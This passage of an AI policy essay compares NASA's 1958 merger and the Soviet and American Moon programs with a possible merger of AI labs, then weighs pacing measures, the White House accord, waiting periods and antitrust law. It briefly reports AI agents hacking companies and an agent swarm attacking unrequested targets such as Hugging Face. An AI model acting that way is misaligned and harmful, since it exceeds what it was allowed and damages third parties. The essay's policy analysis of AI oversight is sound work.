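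The break between Korolev and Glushko certainly did the N1 a lot of harm, and Siddiqi thinks it doomed the rocket, but the program had also started years after Apollo and was short of money. Korolev's choice of propellants was not the problem in itself. When Glushko took over Korolev's old bureau in 1974, he proposed rockets that used the same propellants, liquid oxygen and kerosene. Kuznetsov's engineers eventually got their engines to work, and an American company launched a rocket with two of them in 2013.

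A rival may be the person best able to spot a danger, but his warnings are also the easiest to dismiss. Glushko's warnings about those engines were partly right. After one failed a ground test, he wrote that it was not fit to install on the N1. But he had spent years trying to end the project, so officials had good reason to doubt him.

### When a merged AI program would keep rival teams

A merged program might run several teams as insurance against backing the wrong method. The Thor and Jupiter programs suggest that its leaders should then decide at the start what result would close a team down. Otherwise every team will find reasons to continue, and a Chinese breakthrough could persuade the government to keep them all.

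Rival teams could also survive without anyone planning it. If the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department each wanted its own model, each might back a different former lab, much as the Soviet military backed Glushko. Rivalry could also survive if the old labs kept their staff together under well-known leaders who could bypass the director and appeal to the president. A director who relied on the teams' own test results would find it hard to choose between them, and might fund them all to avoid a mistake. The program would therefore need its own staff who could test any team's models.

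The Soviet atomic bomb project avoided most of this rivalry. Siddiqi calls it an exception among the country's big scientific projects, with no competition until the late 1950s. Its scientists also had less to disagree about because they were copying the American bomb, while a merged AI program at the frontier would have nothing to copy.

Computing power could become a problem in the same way test stands did for the N1. If the favored team got most of the chips, another team might have to show results without enough chips to test its models properly. Reserving a fixed share of chips for testing, which no team could use for training, would remove part of the pressure to cut testing short.

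Los Alamos and Livermore are the best model for teams that are set up to compete. Each AI team could take a different approach, test the other's models, and get as much credit for finding a serious fault as for a new capability. The teams would still compete, but they would gain less by finishing first. The R-16 disaster is a reason to give someone who does not set the schedule the power to stop a release. That person would also need protection from dismissal, since the N1's launch site commander had the authority to object but gave way within a single meeting.

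These rules would do less to restrain the people at the top. Nedelin and Ustinov were not competing for contracts, but both pushed for earlier launches. A director or president determined to beat China could do the same, even if the teams below got along well.

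## The 1958 creation of NASA and the space race

The creation of NASA, the American civilian space agency, is the closest historical parallel to a merger of the AI labs. In 1958 the US government moved most of its space projects from the competing armed services into one organization, but it still faced a strong foreign rival, the Soviet Union. Three years later the United States set out to beat the Soviets to the Moon. The Soviet launch of Sputnik prompted both the merger and the race, so their order does not show that the merger caused the race.

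### Rival satellites

In 1955 a government committee had to choose a plan for the first American satellite. NASA's *Selecting a Satellite Plan* describes three proposals. The Air Force offered its Atlas missile, which was still in development. Wernher von Braun's Army rocket team wanted to launch a five-pound satellite on its Redstone missile. The Naval Research Laboratory proposed a smaller rocket and a 40-pound satellite with much better instruments.

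Three members of the committee preferred the Navy laboratory's plan and two preferred the Army's. Two others said they were not missile experts and sided with the majority. An eighth member was ill that day. According to rumor, he would have voted for the Army's plan, and his vote could have changed the result.

The winning project, Vanguard, then had to negotiate for a launch pad and compete for testing time at Cape Canaveral in Florida. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on October 4, 1957, and Vanguard's first attempt to launch a satellite exploded in December. The government turned back to the Army. Von Braun's team and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, an Army contractor in California, prepared a rocket and a satellite in 84 days, according to NASA. Explorer 1 reached orbit on January 31, 1958.

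Rivalry had slowed Vanguard, but it also gave the country a replacement when Vanguard failed. If the government had broken up von Braun's team after the 1955 decision, it would have had no other satellite ready so soon.

### Three plans to put a person in space

In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to direct space projects until Congress decided on a permanent arrangement. One office now controlled the money, but the military services kept their own teams and competed for its approval. *Other Means to the Same End*, part of a history of early human spaceflight, describes "a rather heated competition" among them that summer.

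The Air Force promised to put someone in orbit by June 1960 for $106.6 million, under a plan called Man in Space Soonest. The Army proposed an easier flight in 1959, in which a Redstone rocket would carry a passenger about 150 miles up and drop him in the Atlantic, at a cost of $10 million to $12 million. The Navy proposed a spacecraft that would inflate into a glider. Hugh Dryden, who directed the government's aeronautics research, told Congress that the Army's flight would have about as much technical value as shooting a young lady from a circus cannon.

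ARPA turned the Army down in July and offered the Air Force only $50 million. The Air Force replied that this would delay the first orbital flight until late 1961 or early 1962. ARPA's director refused to change the offer because President Eisenhower saw no valid role for the military in human spaceflight, according to *Birth of NASA*. In August Eisenhower gave the task to NASA, which had not yet opened.

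Central control of the money had therefore stopped the services from starting three programs, but they kept competing until the president gave the job to NASA. NASA put its first astronaut in orbit in February 1962, about when the Air Force had expected to do so on the smaller budget.

### What the 1958 act combined

Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on July 29, 1958. It made a civilian agency responsible for American space activities, except those "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons, military operations and defense (*National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958*, 1958, reproduced by JAXA). The act did not specify who would run human spaceflight. It let NASA hire about 260 people outside the civil-service grades. A merged AI program would probably need a similar exception for many more of its staff.

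The merger took 21 months. The dates below come mainly from NASA, and the $117 million from National Archives' *Executive Order 10783* (1958).

| Date | What NASA took over | Previous owner |
|---|---|---|
| October 1, 1958 | The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, with more than 8,000 employees | Independent agency |
| October 1, 1958 | Responsibility for lunar probes, scientific satellites and large rocket engines, with $117 million | ARPA and the Air Force |
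| November 1958 | Vanguard's staff and remaining money | Navy |
| December 3, 1958 | Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Army |
| July 1, 1960 | Von Braun's team, with 4,600 employees | Army |

The Army fought the transfers in the press, and Eisenhower had to order it to give up the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The Army kept von Braun's team for another 19 months, although NASA could assign the team work directly. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the Moon landings, the Army had by then lost its role in space and had no use for Saturn, the large rocket the team was developing.

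NASA left most of these groups intact. Many of Vanguard's staff stayed in their old offices until a new center opened in 1960, and von Braun's people stayed in Alabama and became the Marshall Space Flight Center. The old teams could have become factions, and in 1961 and 1962 two centers did disagree about how to reach the Moon. Marshall wanted to assemble or refuel a large spacecraft in Earth orbit. The human spaceflight center in Houston preferred to send a small lander down from a ship that stayed in lunar orbit.

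In June 1962 von Braun surprised his staff by accepting Houston's plan, which he thought had the best chance of meeting the deadline. Giving way was probably easier for him than for the Soviet designers Korolev and Glushko, because Marshall would build the Saturn rockets under either plan.

### What the military kept

The satellites that photographed the Soviet Union stayed outside NASA. In 1960 Eisenhower put them under a secret office because he did not trust the Air Force to run them alone. The Air Force also kept Dyna-Soar, a planned winged spacecraft, and in December 1963 replaced it with a program for a small military space station, the Manned Orbiting Laboratory.

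The Air Force wanted a larger role than this. In December 1960 it sent its commanders a newsletter that praised the service's competence in space and largely ignored NASA. Newspapers reported that the Air Force was campaigning to take over NASA's work. *Into the Unknown Together* (Erickson 2005) finds little evidence of such a campaign. Erickson thinks there was at most a clumsy publicity effort by a group of space enthusiasts. The chairman of the House space committee was worried enough to write to President Kennedy in March 1961. Kennedy answered that he did not intend to subordinate NASA's work to the Defense Department's.

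That month Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made the Air Force responsible for nearly all new military space development, which ended most of the competition among the services. But he kept control of the money, and the secretary of the Air Force compared the arrangement to "getting a franchise to run a bus line in the Sahara desert."

In early 1963 McNamara proposed that the Defense Department take over Gemini, NASA's program of two-person flights. NASA replied that a change of management would delay the Moon landing and make the Americans less likely to get there before the Russians. The Air Force did not want Gemini either, partly because it feared losing Dyna-Soar. Like the Soviet designers, NASA was using the race with the other country to defend itself against a domestic rival.

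McNamara canceled Dyna-Soar in December 1963 because he thought Gemini made it largely redundant. President Nixon canceled the Manned Orbiting Laboratory in June 1969, after the government had spent $1.4 billion on it. Neither program flew a crew. Erickson finds that NASA asked for neither cancellation, and that the Air Force's conflict with McNamara was far worse than any it had with NASA.

The Air Force and NASA remained rivals in human spaceflight for eleven years after the merger, but mostly over budgets and responsibilities. The Air Force wanted people in orbit for military purposes and was not trying to beat NASA to the Moon, so NASA had little reason to skip tests to stay ahead of it. The Defense Department might similarly keep military AI projects out of a merged program. Those projects would add to the pressure to race only if they competed with the merged program for the same breakthroughs.

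### Budgets and deadlines

NASA was not in a great hurry before 1961. In January of that year a Redstone rocket carried a chimpanzee higher and farther than planned, and von Braun insisted on another flight without a passenger. That test flew on March 24, when the astronaut Alan Shepard might otherwise have flown. The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space on April 12, and Shepard followed on May 5. Without the extra test, an American might have been first, though nobody at NASA knew when Gagarin would fly.

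Gagarin's flight led President Kennedy to seek a space program that the United States could win. On April 20 he asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson for one in a memorandum, which is listed in the notes to *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*. Von Braun replied that the United States had an excellent chance of landing people on the Moon first, because the Soviet Union would also need a much larger rocket than it had. On May 25 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a Moon landing before the end of the decade.

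An early draft of Kennedy's speech had set 1967 as the deadline. *The NASA Position* says American leaders may have chosen that year because they expected a spectacular Soviet space feat for the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution. NASA asked for a looser deadline, and the White House agreed. With no domestic competitor, NASA could ask for more time before it committed to a date, although the new deadline still left it very little slack.

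The table shows what NASA spent in each budget year, which then ended in June, according to federal budget records.

| Year | Spending ($ billion) | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 1960 | 0.4 | 0.4% |
| 1961 | 0.7 | 0.8% |
| 1962 | 1.3 | 1.2% |
| 1963 | 2.6 | 2.3% |
| 1964 | 4.2 | 3.5% |
| 1965 | 5.1 | 4.3% |
| 1966 | 5.9 | 4.4% |
| 1967 | 5.4 | 3.4% |
| 1968 | 4.7 | 2.7% |
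| 1969 | 4.3 | 2.3% |

Some of the early growth in NASA's budget was money that other agencies had already been spending on the same projects. The increase after 1961 was mostly new spending.

Even this was not enough for some of NASA's managers. By May 1962 they had identified costs $425 million above the budget the White House had sent to Congress, according to NASA. That fall the head of human spaceflight wanted about $400 million more to land on the Moon sooner. NASA's administrator, James Webb, refused to ask for it or take it from other programs. Kennedy told Webb in November that everything NASA did should be tied to reaching the Moon ahead of the Russians, but the extra money never came. Webb could resist some of the pressure to go faster, even from the president.

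The United States also kept racing when the Soviet Union seemed to have dropped out. In the fall of 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, denied that his country was trying to reach the Moon. Kennedy answered that the United States would continue anyway, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Moon Shot* (1963). Congress was less determined, and on October 10 the House voted 302 to 32 for a bill that gave NASA $612 million less than Kennedy had requested.

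### Sputnik as a common cause

Sputnik led the Eisenhower administration to create a civilian space agency and many Americans to believe they were losing a contest. The United States might have sped up after 1958 even if the military services had kept all their projects, so comparing the years before and after the merger cannot measure its effect.

The years between the merger and Kennedy's decision are more informative. In September 1959 a Soviet probe hit the Moon, and in October another photographed its far side. NASA's history describes a milder American reaction than the one to Sputnik, and notes that the country now had an agency to meet the challenge. The agency may have reassured people, but Eisenhower also disliked racing to the Moon for prestige, and he did not start a crash program. Kennedy inherited the same agency and the same rival, and NASA's share of federal spending rose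 more than fivefold in five years. Gagarin's flight and the change of president explain that increase better than the merger does.

There is also little sign that the merger alarmed the Soviet Union. Its leaders did not approve their own Moon landing until 1964, partly because for several years they did not think the Americans were serious about one, according to The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo*. One of Korolev's engineers suggested that an American launch in May 1964, which put a model of the Apollo spacecraft into orbit on a Saturn rocket, may have changed Korolev's mind. If Chinese leaders reacted the same way, they would worry more about what the merged program built than about who owned the American labs. But NASA was a civilian agency that published much of its work, and a secret AI program with military customers would probably be more alarming.

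The merger could still have contributed to the race by making it possible. By the time Kennedy took office, NASA already had the organization and many of the projects that the Moon program needed. Without NASA, he might have given the job to the Air Force or decided that nobody could do it, and the historical record is not enough to determine which.

### The offer of a joint landing

On September 20, 1963, Kennedy proposed to the United Nations a joint expedition to the Moon with the Soviet Union, asking why the first flight there should be "a matter of national competition" (JFK Library, *Address Before the 18th General Assembly of the United Nations*, 1963). He had privately suggested the idea to Khrushchev in 1961, but Arthur Schlesinger had forgotten this when he added the proposal to the 1963 speech.

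Having a single civilian agency made the offer easier. If the Army, Navy and Air Force had each been running a Moon program, Kennedy would have had to win over three services that were preparing to fight the Soviet Union. Webb did not object when he heard about the offer, but he worried that nobody had warned Congress. Dryden, by then Webb's deputy, already had a Soviet counterpart, Anatoly Blagonravov, who had written to him earlier that month that talks about a joint landing should begin once both countries had landed instruments on the Moon.

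Civilian control may have mattered more than the merger. The Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces strongly opposed cooperation in space, according to The Space Review, but Khrushchev's son later wrote that his father had been generally receptive to it. The Soviet government stopped seriously considering cooperation after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963.

American opposition came mainly from Congress. Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on human spaceflight, told his staff that he would as soon cooperate with "any rattlesnake in Texas". Another House subcommittee came within one vote of cutting NASA's budget to $4.2 billion. In December Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without congressional consent. DPLA's *The Beginnings of Cooperation* presents this restriction as a sign of the national mood. According to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, Webb had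 used Apollo's money to build a powerful group of supporters for NASA. They helped protect the program, but many had backed it as a way to beat the Soviet Union.

A joint program might also have been slow. In RAND's *The proposal for a joint lunar expedition* (1964), Alton Frye expected that combining the two countries' hardware would delay a landing until well into the 1970s and raise the cost. He thought the case for a joint program had to be political. For AI, such a delay could be an advantage. The director of a merged program could negotiate with China for every American lab, but would probably meet the same resistance if Congress had paid for the program in order to win.

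### The Apollo 1 fire

On January 27, 1967, astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died on the launch pad when fire broke out in their spacecraft during a rehearsal. They were due to make the first crewed Apollo flight a few weeks later. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and a lot of material that burned easily in it. The hatch opened inward, so the crew could not pull it open once the fire had raised the pressure.

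Investigators thought an electrical arc was the most likely cause. They found poor wiring, design and quality control, and criticized NASA for not treating the test as hazardous. The spacecraft had arrived in Florida with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished, and engineers had ordered hundreds more since. Gene Kranz, a flight director, later recalled telling his staff that they had cared too much about the schedule and ignored problems they saw every day.

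The schedule was only one of the causes. NASA had chosen pure oxygen because it made the cabin simpler and lighter, and using it safely since the first crewed flights had made people complacent. The pressure to hurry came more directly from the deadline Kennedy had set almost six years earlier in response to the Soviet Union. By then, a Soviet crew was not about to overtake the Americans. No cosmonaut had flown since March 1965, while NASA had launched ten Gemini crews. A merged AI program could likewise keep hurrying to meet a date after the reason for choosing it had weakened.

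NASA then flew no astronauts for more than 20 months while engineers redesigned the hatch, removed flammable materials and changed the mixture of gases on the launch pad. A pause that long would be difficult for a company with close competitors. No other American program could replace Apollo during the delay, and Congress did not cancel it. But NASA stopped only after three people had died. The Soviet program, which was still divided among rival designers, was no more careful. In April 1967 it launched a cosmonaut in a new spacecraft that had failed in uncrewed tests, and he died when the parachutes did not work.

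### Sending Apollo 8 to the Moon

By August 1968 the lunar lander was behind schedule. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, proposed sending the second crewed flight to the Moon without it rather than waiting to test it in Earth orbit. Webb was shocked at first, but NASA approved the plan on the condition that the first crewed flight, Apollo 7, succeeded that October.

The mission was dangerous. Nobody had yet flown on a Saturn V, the rocket that would carry the crew. On its last test, in April, the rocket had shaken violently, two engines had shut down early, and a third had failed to restart. The astronauts would also depend on a single engine to leave lunar orbit. Unlike the crew of Apollo 13 in 1970, they would have no lander to use as a lifeboat.

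Fear of a Soviet flight contributed to the decision. American intelligence had estimated in April that cosmonauts might fly around the Moon in the second half of 1968, though it considered 1969 more likely. In September the Soviet Union sent Zond 5 around the Moon with tortoises aboard and brought it back to Earth. But Low's main reason was that the lander was late. Waiting for it could have delayed NASA by months and endangered the 1969 landing, while a flight to the Moon would let NASA practice navigation and communication. The Soviet threat probably made people more willing to accept a plan they already had good technical reasons to support.

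NASA also took precautions. Von Braun's engineers found ways to fix the rocket's problems, and NASA waited for the results of Apollo 7 before publicly committing in November to send Apollo 8 to the Moon. The spacecraft entered lunar orbit on December 24, 1968, and returned safely. The Soviet Union had been more cautious than many Americans feared. Zond 6 lost cabin pressure and crashed on its return in November, and no cosmonaut ever flew to the Moon.

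## Slowing the companies without merging them

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA could stop flying astronauts for 20 months because no other American program could overtake it. Separate AI companies could have the same freedom if a law or agreement made them all slow down together. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes this pacing from a pause because the pace can rise again when security and institutions are ready. Leicht complains that nobody knows how it would work, although several fairly detailed proposals now exist.

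### How each measure changes a lab's incentives

Shared safety requirements make hurrying expensive for every lab. In the example of companies A and B, A gains 15 by hurrying if B is careful and 30 if B hurries too. An expected penalty above 30 would make A careful whatever B did, while one between 15 and 30 would make A careful only if it trusted B to be careful. To bring the expected penalty above 30, the fine has to exceed 120, more than the whole prize, if inspectors catch one in four hurried releases. If they catch nine in ten, a fine of 34 is enough.

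Some states already have such requirements. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), from the lawmakers behind three of them, calls recent cases of AI agents hacking companies a warning shot. There is no federal equivalent yet. In June OpenAI published a blueprint for one, and House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a bipartisan draft bill that same week, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026).

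Placing outside evaluators in the labs would raise the chance of catching a violation. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes a plan by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to give them offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. They could watch a model's training as well as test the finished product. Their presence would also give each lab better evidence that its rivals were keeping their word.

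*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests limiting how labs use their computing power. Companies might have to spend at least 70% of it on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. They would also have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research, so a lab that disguised other work as safety research would be giving that work to its competitors. Labs could still race with the remaining 5%, but they could not speed up by taking chips away from safety research.

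The same proposal includes a limit on the risk each company poses, as estimated by outside assessors, and gives the example of 1% existential risk per month. A company at that limit would pose a risk of about 11% a year, and five such companies would together pose about 45%, if their risks are independent. The limit for each company would therefore have to be stricter the more companies there are, while a merged program would need only one limit. Lifland and colleagues think a risk limit would be the best system if the government ran it well, but also the easiest for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse.

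A waiting period would stop a lab, for a fixed time, from using a new model to improve the next one. A lab that cut its safety tests from 60 days to 45 would not speed up its research if it had to wait 60 days anyway. But it would still have a reason to finish training before its rivals, because its wait would end sooner, and to start selling its model before they sold theirs.

Companies can also make pledges that bind them only if their rivals comply. Suppose A promises to be careful for as long as B is. If B hurries, A will hurry too, so B can expect 30 from hurrying instead of 60. B does better by being careful and getting 45. But if the chance that A finds out in time is less than half, B is better off cheating.

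In June 2026, Anthropic said a pause would require the leading labs to take part and to have a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American. Under those terms, one lab's refusal would free all the others to continue. Competitor clauses in the labs' safety policies have the same weakness.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI planned to work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

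Such a promise could make a race safer before anyone invoked it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when capabilities are public, a leader ahead by 0.1 can raise its safety from 0.2 to the maximum of 1 if the runner-up's enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.1. A runner-up that would rather help a careful leader than beat it has low enmity, so the leader can take every precaution.

But OpenAI decides which projects qualify. It still competes with all the other leading labs, so it has evidently not decided that any of them qualifies. If several labs were equally close to success, each could also claim that the others should help it.

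Keeping the promise would be expensive, too. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors in September, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Those investors would presumably object if the company gave up the race to help Anthropic or Google. The promise would also amount to a partial merger, and would take effect only at the end of the race, after years of competition.

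### The July letter and the September essay

In late July 2026, employees of several frontier labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. More than 1,000 employees had signed within about a week, and the total later passed 1,300, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The signers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

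The letter has no legal force and did not ask any company to slow down immediately. The September agreement between the United States and China to hold regular talks on AI goes a little way toward meeting the letter's request, but it sets no limit on the speed of AI development. IFP wants the two governments to use those talks to draft guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to check compliance.

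Amodei took up the letter's phrase in an essay on September 12. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA* (Puel, 2026) reports that in January he had considered it fundamentally impossible to slow AI down, because authoritarian countries would carry on regardless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

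He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm it. His plan starts with evaluators inside each lab. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" within an hour. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working out. Altman also said OpenAI would give evaluators similar access and did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. None of these replies committed a company to a particular speed.

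David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or a stunt for the election season. The dare is a reasonable test of sincerity, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, the problem common rules are supposed to solve.

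### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord therefore covers all five leading labs.

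The accord fits on a page, plus another for the signatures. It calls for four layers of control at each company that trains frontier models:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems

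The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord acknowledges that laws might eventually make sense, but creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility.

Amodei reported in November that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, a partial step toward the third layer. The other companies' progress is harder to judge. Full compliance alone would not slow any company down, because the accord requires companies to check their models but does not limit how fast they build new ones. The accord might still make labs less tempted to skip tests, since a lab would have to hide the omission from its auditor and its own board.

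### The November proposal and Anthropic's shorter wait

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, proposes legislation for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to submit to outside testing, let evaluators in, and assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. The government could block training as well as releases. It could also set capability thresholds that a model could exceed only if its safeguards had improved to match.

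The most specific proposal would make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. The aim is to keep AI models from building their own successors in an accelerating loop that people can no longer follow.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, though it can still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the company's six-week delay in training its next model "very substantial", because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

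Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It has paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures can keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not see these steps as a disaster, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

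Two analyses have estimated how much time the waits would gain. The first two columns of estimates are from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), and the last is from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Length of wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
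|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The delays are short because labs can keep working with their previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland's figures assume the rule covers every small improvement, but the proposed law covers only significantly more capable models, so labs might avoid it by improving their models in small steps.

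Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay can still hurt Anthropic, because a competitor can win customers in six weeks. A company that slows down alone can therefore lose a good deal of business without slowing the field much, which is a strong argument for rules that bind every lab.

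The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he corrects the lower speed to 85 km/h.

### When a joint slowdown could break antitrust law

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, such as those that fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. A lab that slows down on its own has made no agreement, so the ban doesn't apply. If labs agree to delay training or releases, they are limiting what they offer customers, and a court might condemn the agreement outright.

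Good intentions may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court rejected the idea that competition itself was the danger. Antitrust law can also apply to agreements to slow innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed to delay the development of pollution controls. The defendants settled without admitting guilt.

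Six days after Amodei's first essay, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they argue that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly through the public statements of September 12, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the July letter. The plaintiffs will have to prove there was an agreement, and executives' public praise for an essay seems weak evidence of one.

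The plaintiffs in the antitrust lawsuit against four AI companies do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They also accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A law that slows every lab would avoid the antitrust problem, because the labs would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with each other.

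The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress later extended to joint production, gives limited antitrust protection to companies that do research together. Courts must judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government within 90 days of signing, anyone who successfully sues them can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages.

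This would help labs that wanted to develop safety tests together, but it would probably not help them slow down. A promise by each lab to train fewer models of its own would restrict its research outside the joint project. The act generally does not cover agreements with such restrictions, unless they are reasonably necessary to protect confidential information.

AI companies have therefore asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions. But the two requests are compatible,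 because an agreement between companies could cover the time before a law takes effect. Amodei asked for less in his essay, suggesting that the government mediate or "at least enable" talks between labs.

Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of them, and its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most preferred guidance from the agencies. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One panelist pointed out that industries have long used safety to justify standards that keep competitors out.

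A review letter would reassure the labs about a government lawsuit, but it would not stop customers from suing. The White House accord would not protect the labs either if their regular meetings led to a deal on release dates. The Supreme Court held in a 1940 case about oil companies that officials' informal approval does not make an illegal agreement legal.

Another route is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and gives companies that follow them a defense against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no alternative less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. Governments have used this power to increase or coordinate supplies, and using it to slow an industry would probably be challenged in court.

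### Whether slowing down gives up the lead over China

Sacks and others object that a domestic slowdown lets China catch up. Amodei accepts that this limits how much American labs can slow down, and estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

Amodei argues that the American lead is long enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States can restrain China in other ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei backs three bills that would tighten controls on chips. Lifland and colleagues add that pacing American labs would slow China too, since Chinese labs learn from American models and methods.

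This answer is fairly convincing for the waiting period alone. By Lifland's estimates, a wait of 60 to 90 days would set American labs back two to five months, which is less than Amodei's estimate of their lead. The delay could erase the whole lead if China is only a few months behind, as some other estimates suggest, and learns little from American models.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. But American labs lead China by only 6 to 12 months, so giving up that lead cannot gain them two years unless China slows down too or the lead grows. Gould and Bostock also doubt that his proposals would gain a year or two. Lifland thinks safety requires many years, and would pause AI research immediately to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume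 research as slowly as he could without losing.

Amodei also wants an agreement with China, though he expects one on the speed of AI development to be much harder to reach than a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. He argues that each side would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares such an agreement to Cold War treaties that limited missiles but left both sides able to deter an attack.

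The objection about China also applies to a merged program, which could not safely delay by more than America's lead, although pooling chips might lengthen that lead. Anyone who rejects a 60-day wait because of China should also doubt that a merged program would have much time to spare.

### Pacing compared with a merger

| | Voluntary pledges | A law for every American lab | A merger |
|---|---|---|---|
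| Pressure between American labs | Falls while each lab trusts the others | Falls for whatever the law covers | Ends between companies, but may return between teams |
| Foreign reaction | Unlikely to cause alarm | Unlikely to cause alarm | More likely to cause alarm, especially if the program is secret |
| Enforcement | Reputation, and pressure from staff and customers | Fines and blocked releases, with inspectors at every lab | Direct orders from the program's leaders |
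| Ease of reversing it | Any lab can leave | Congress can repeal or change it | Very hard to restore separate companies |

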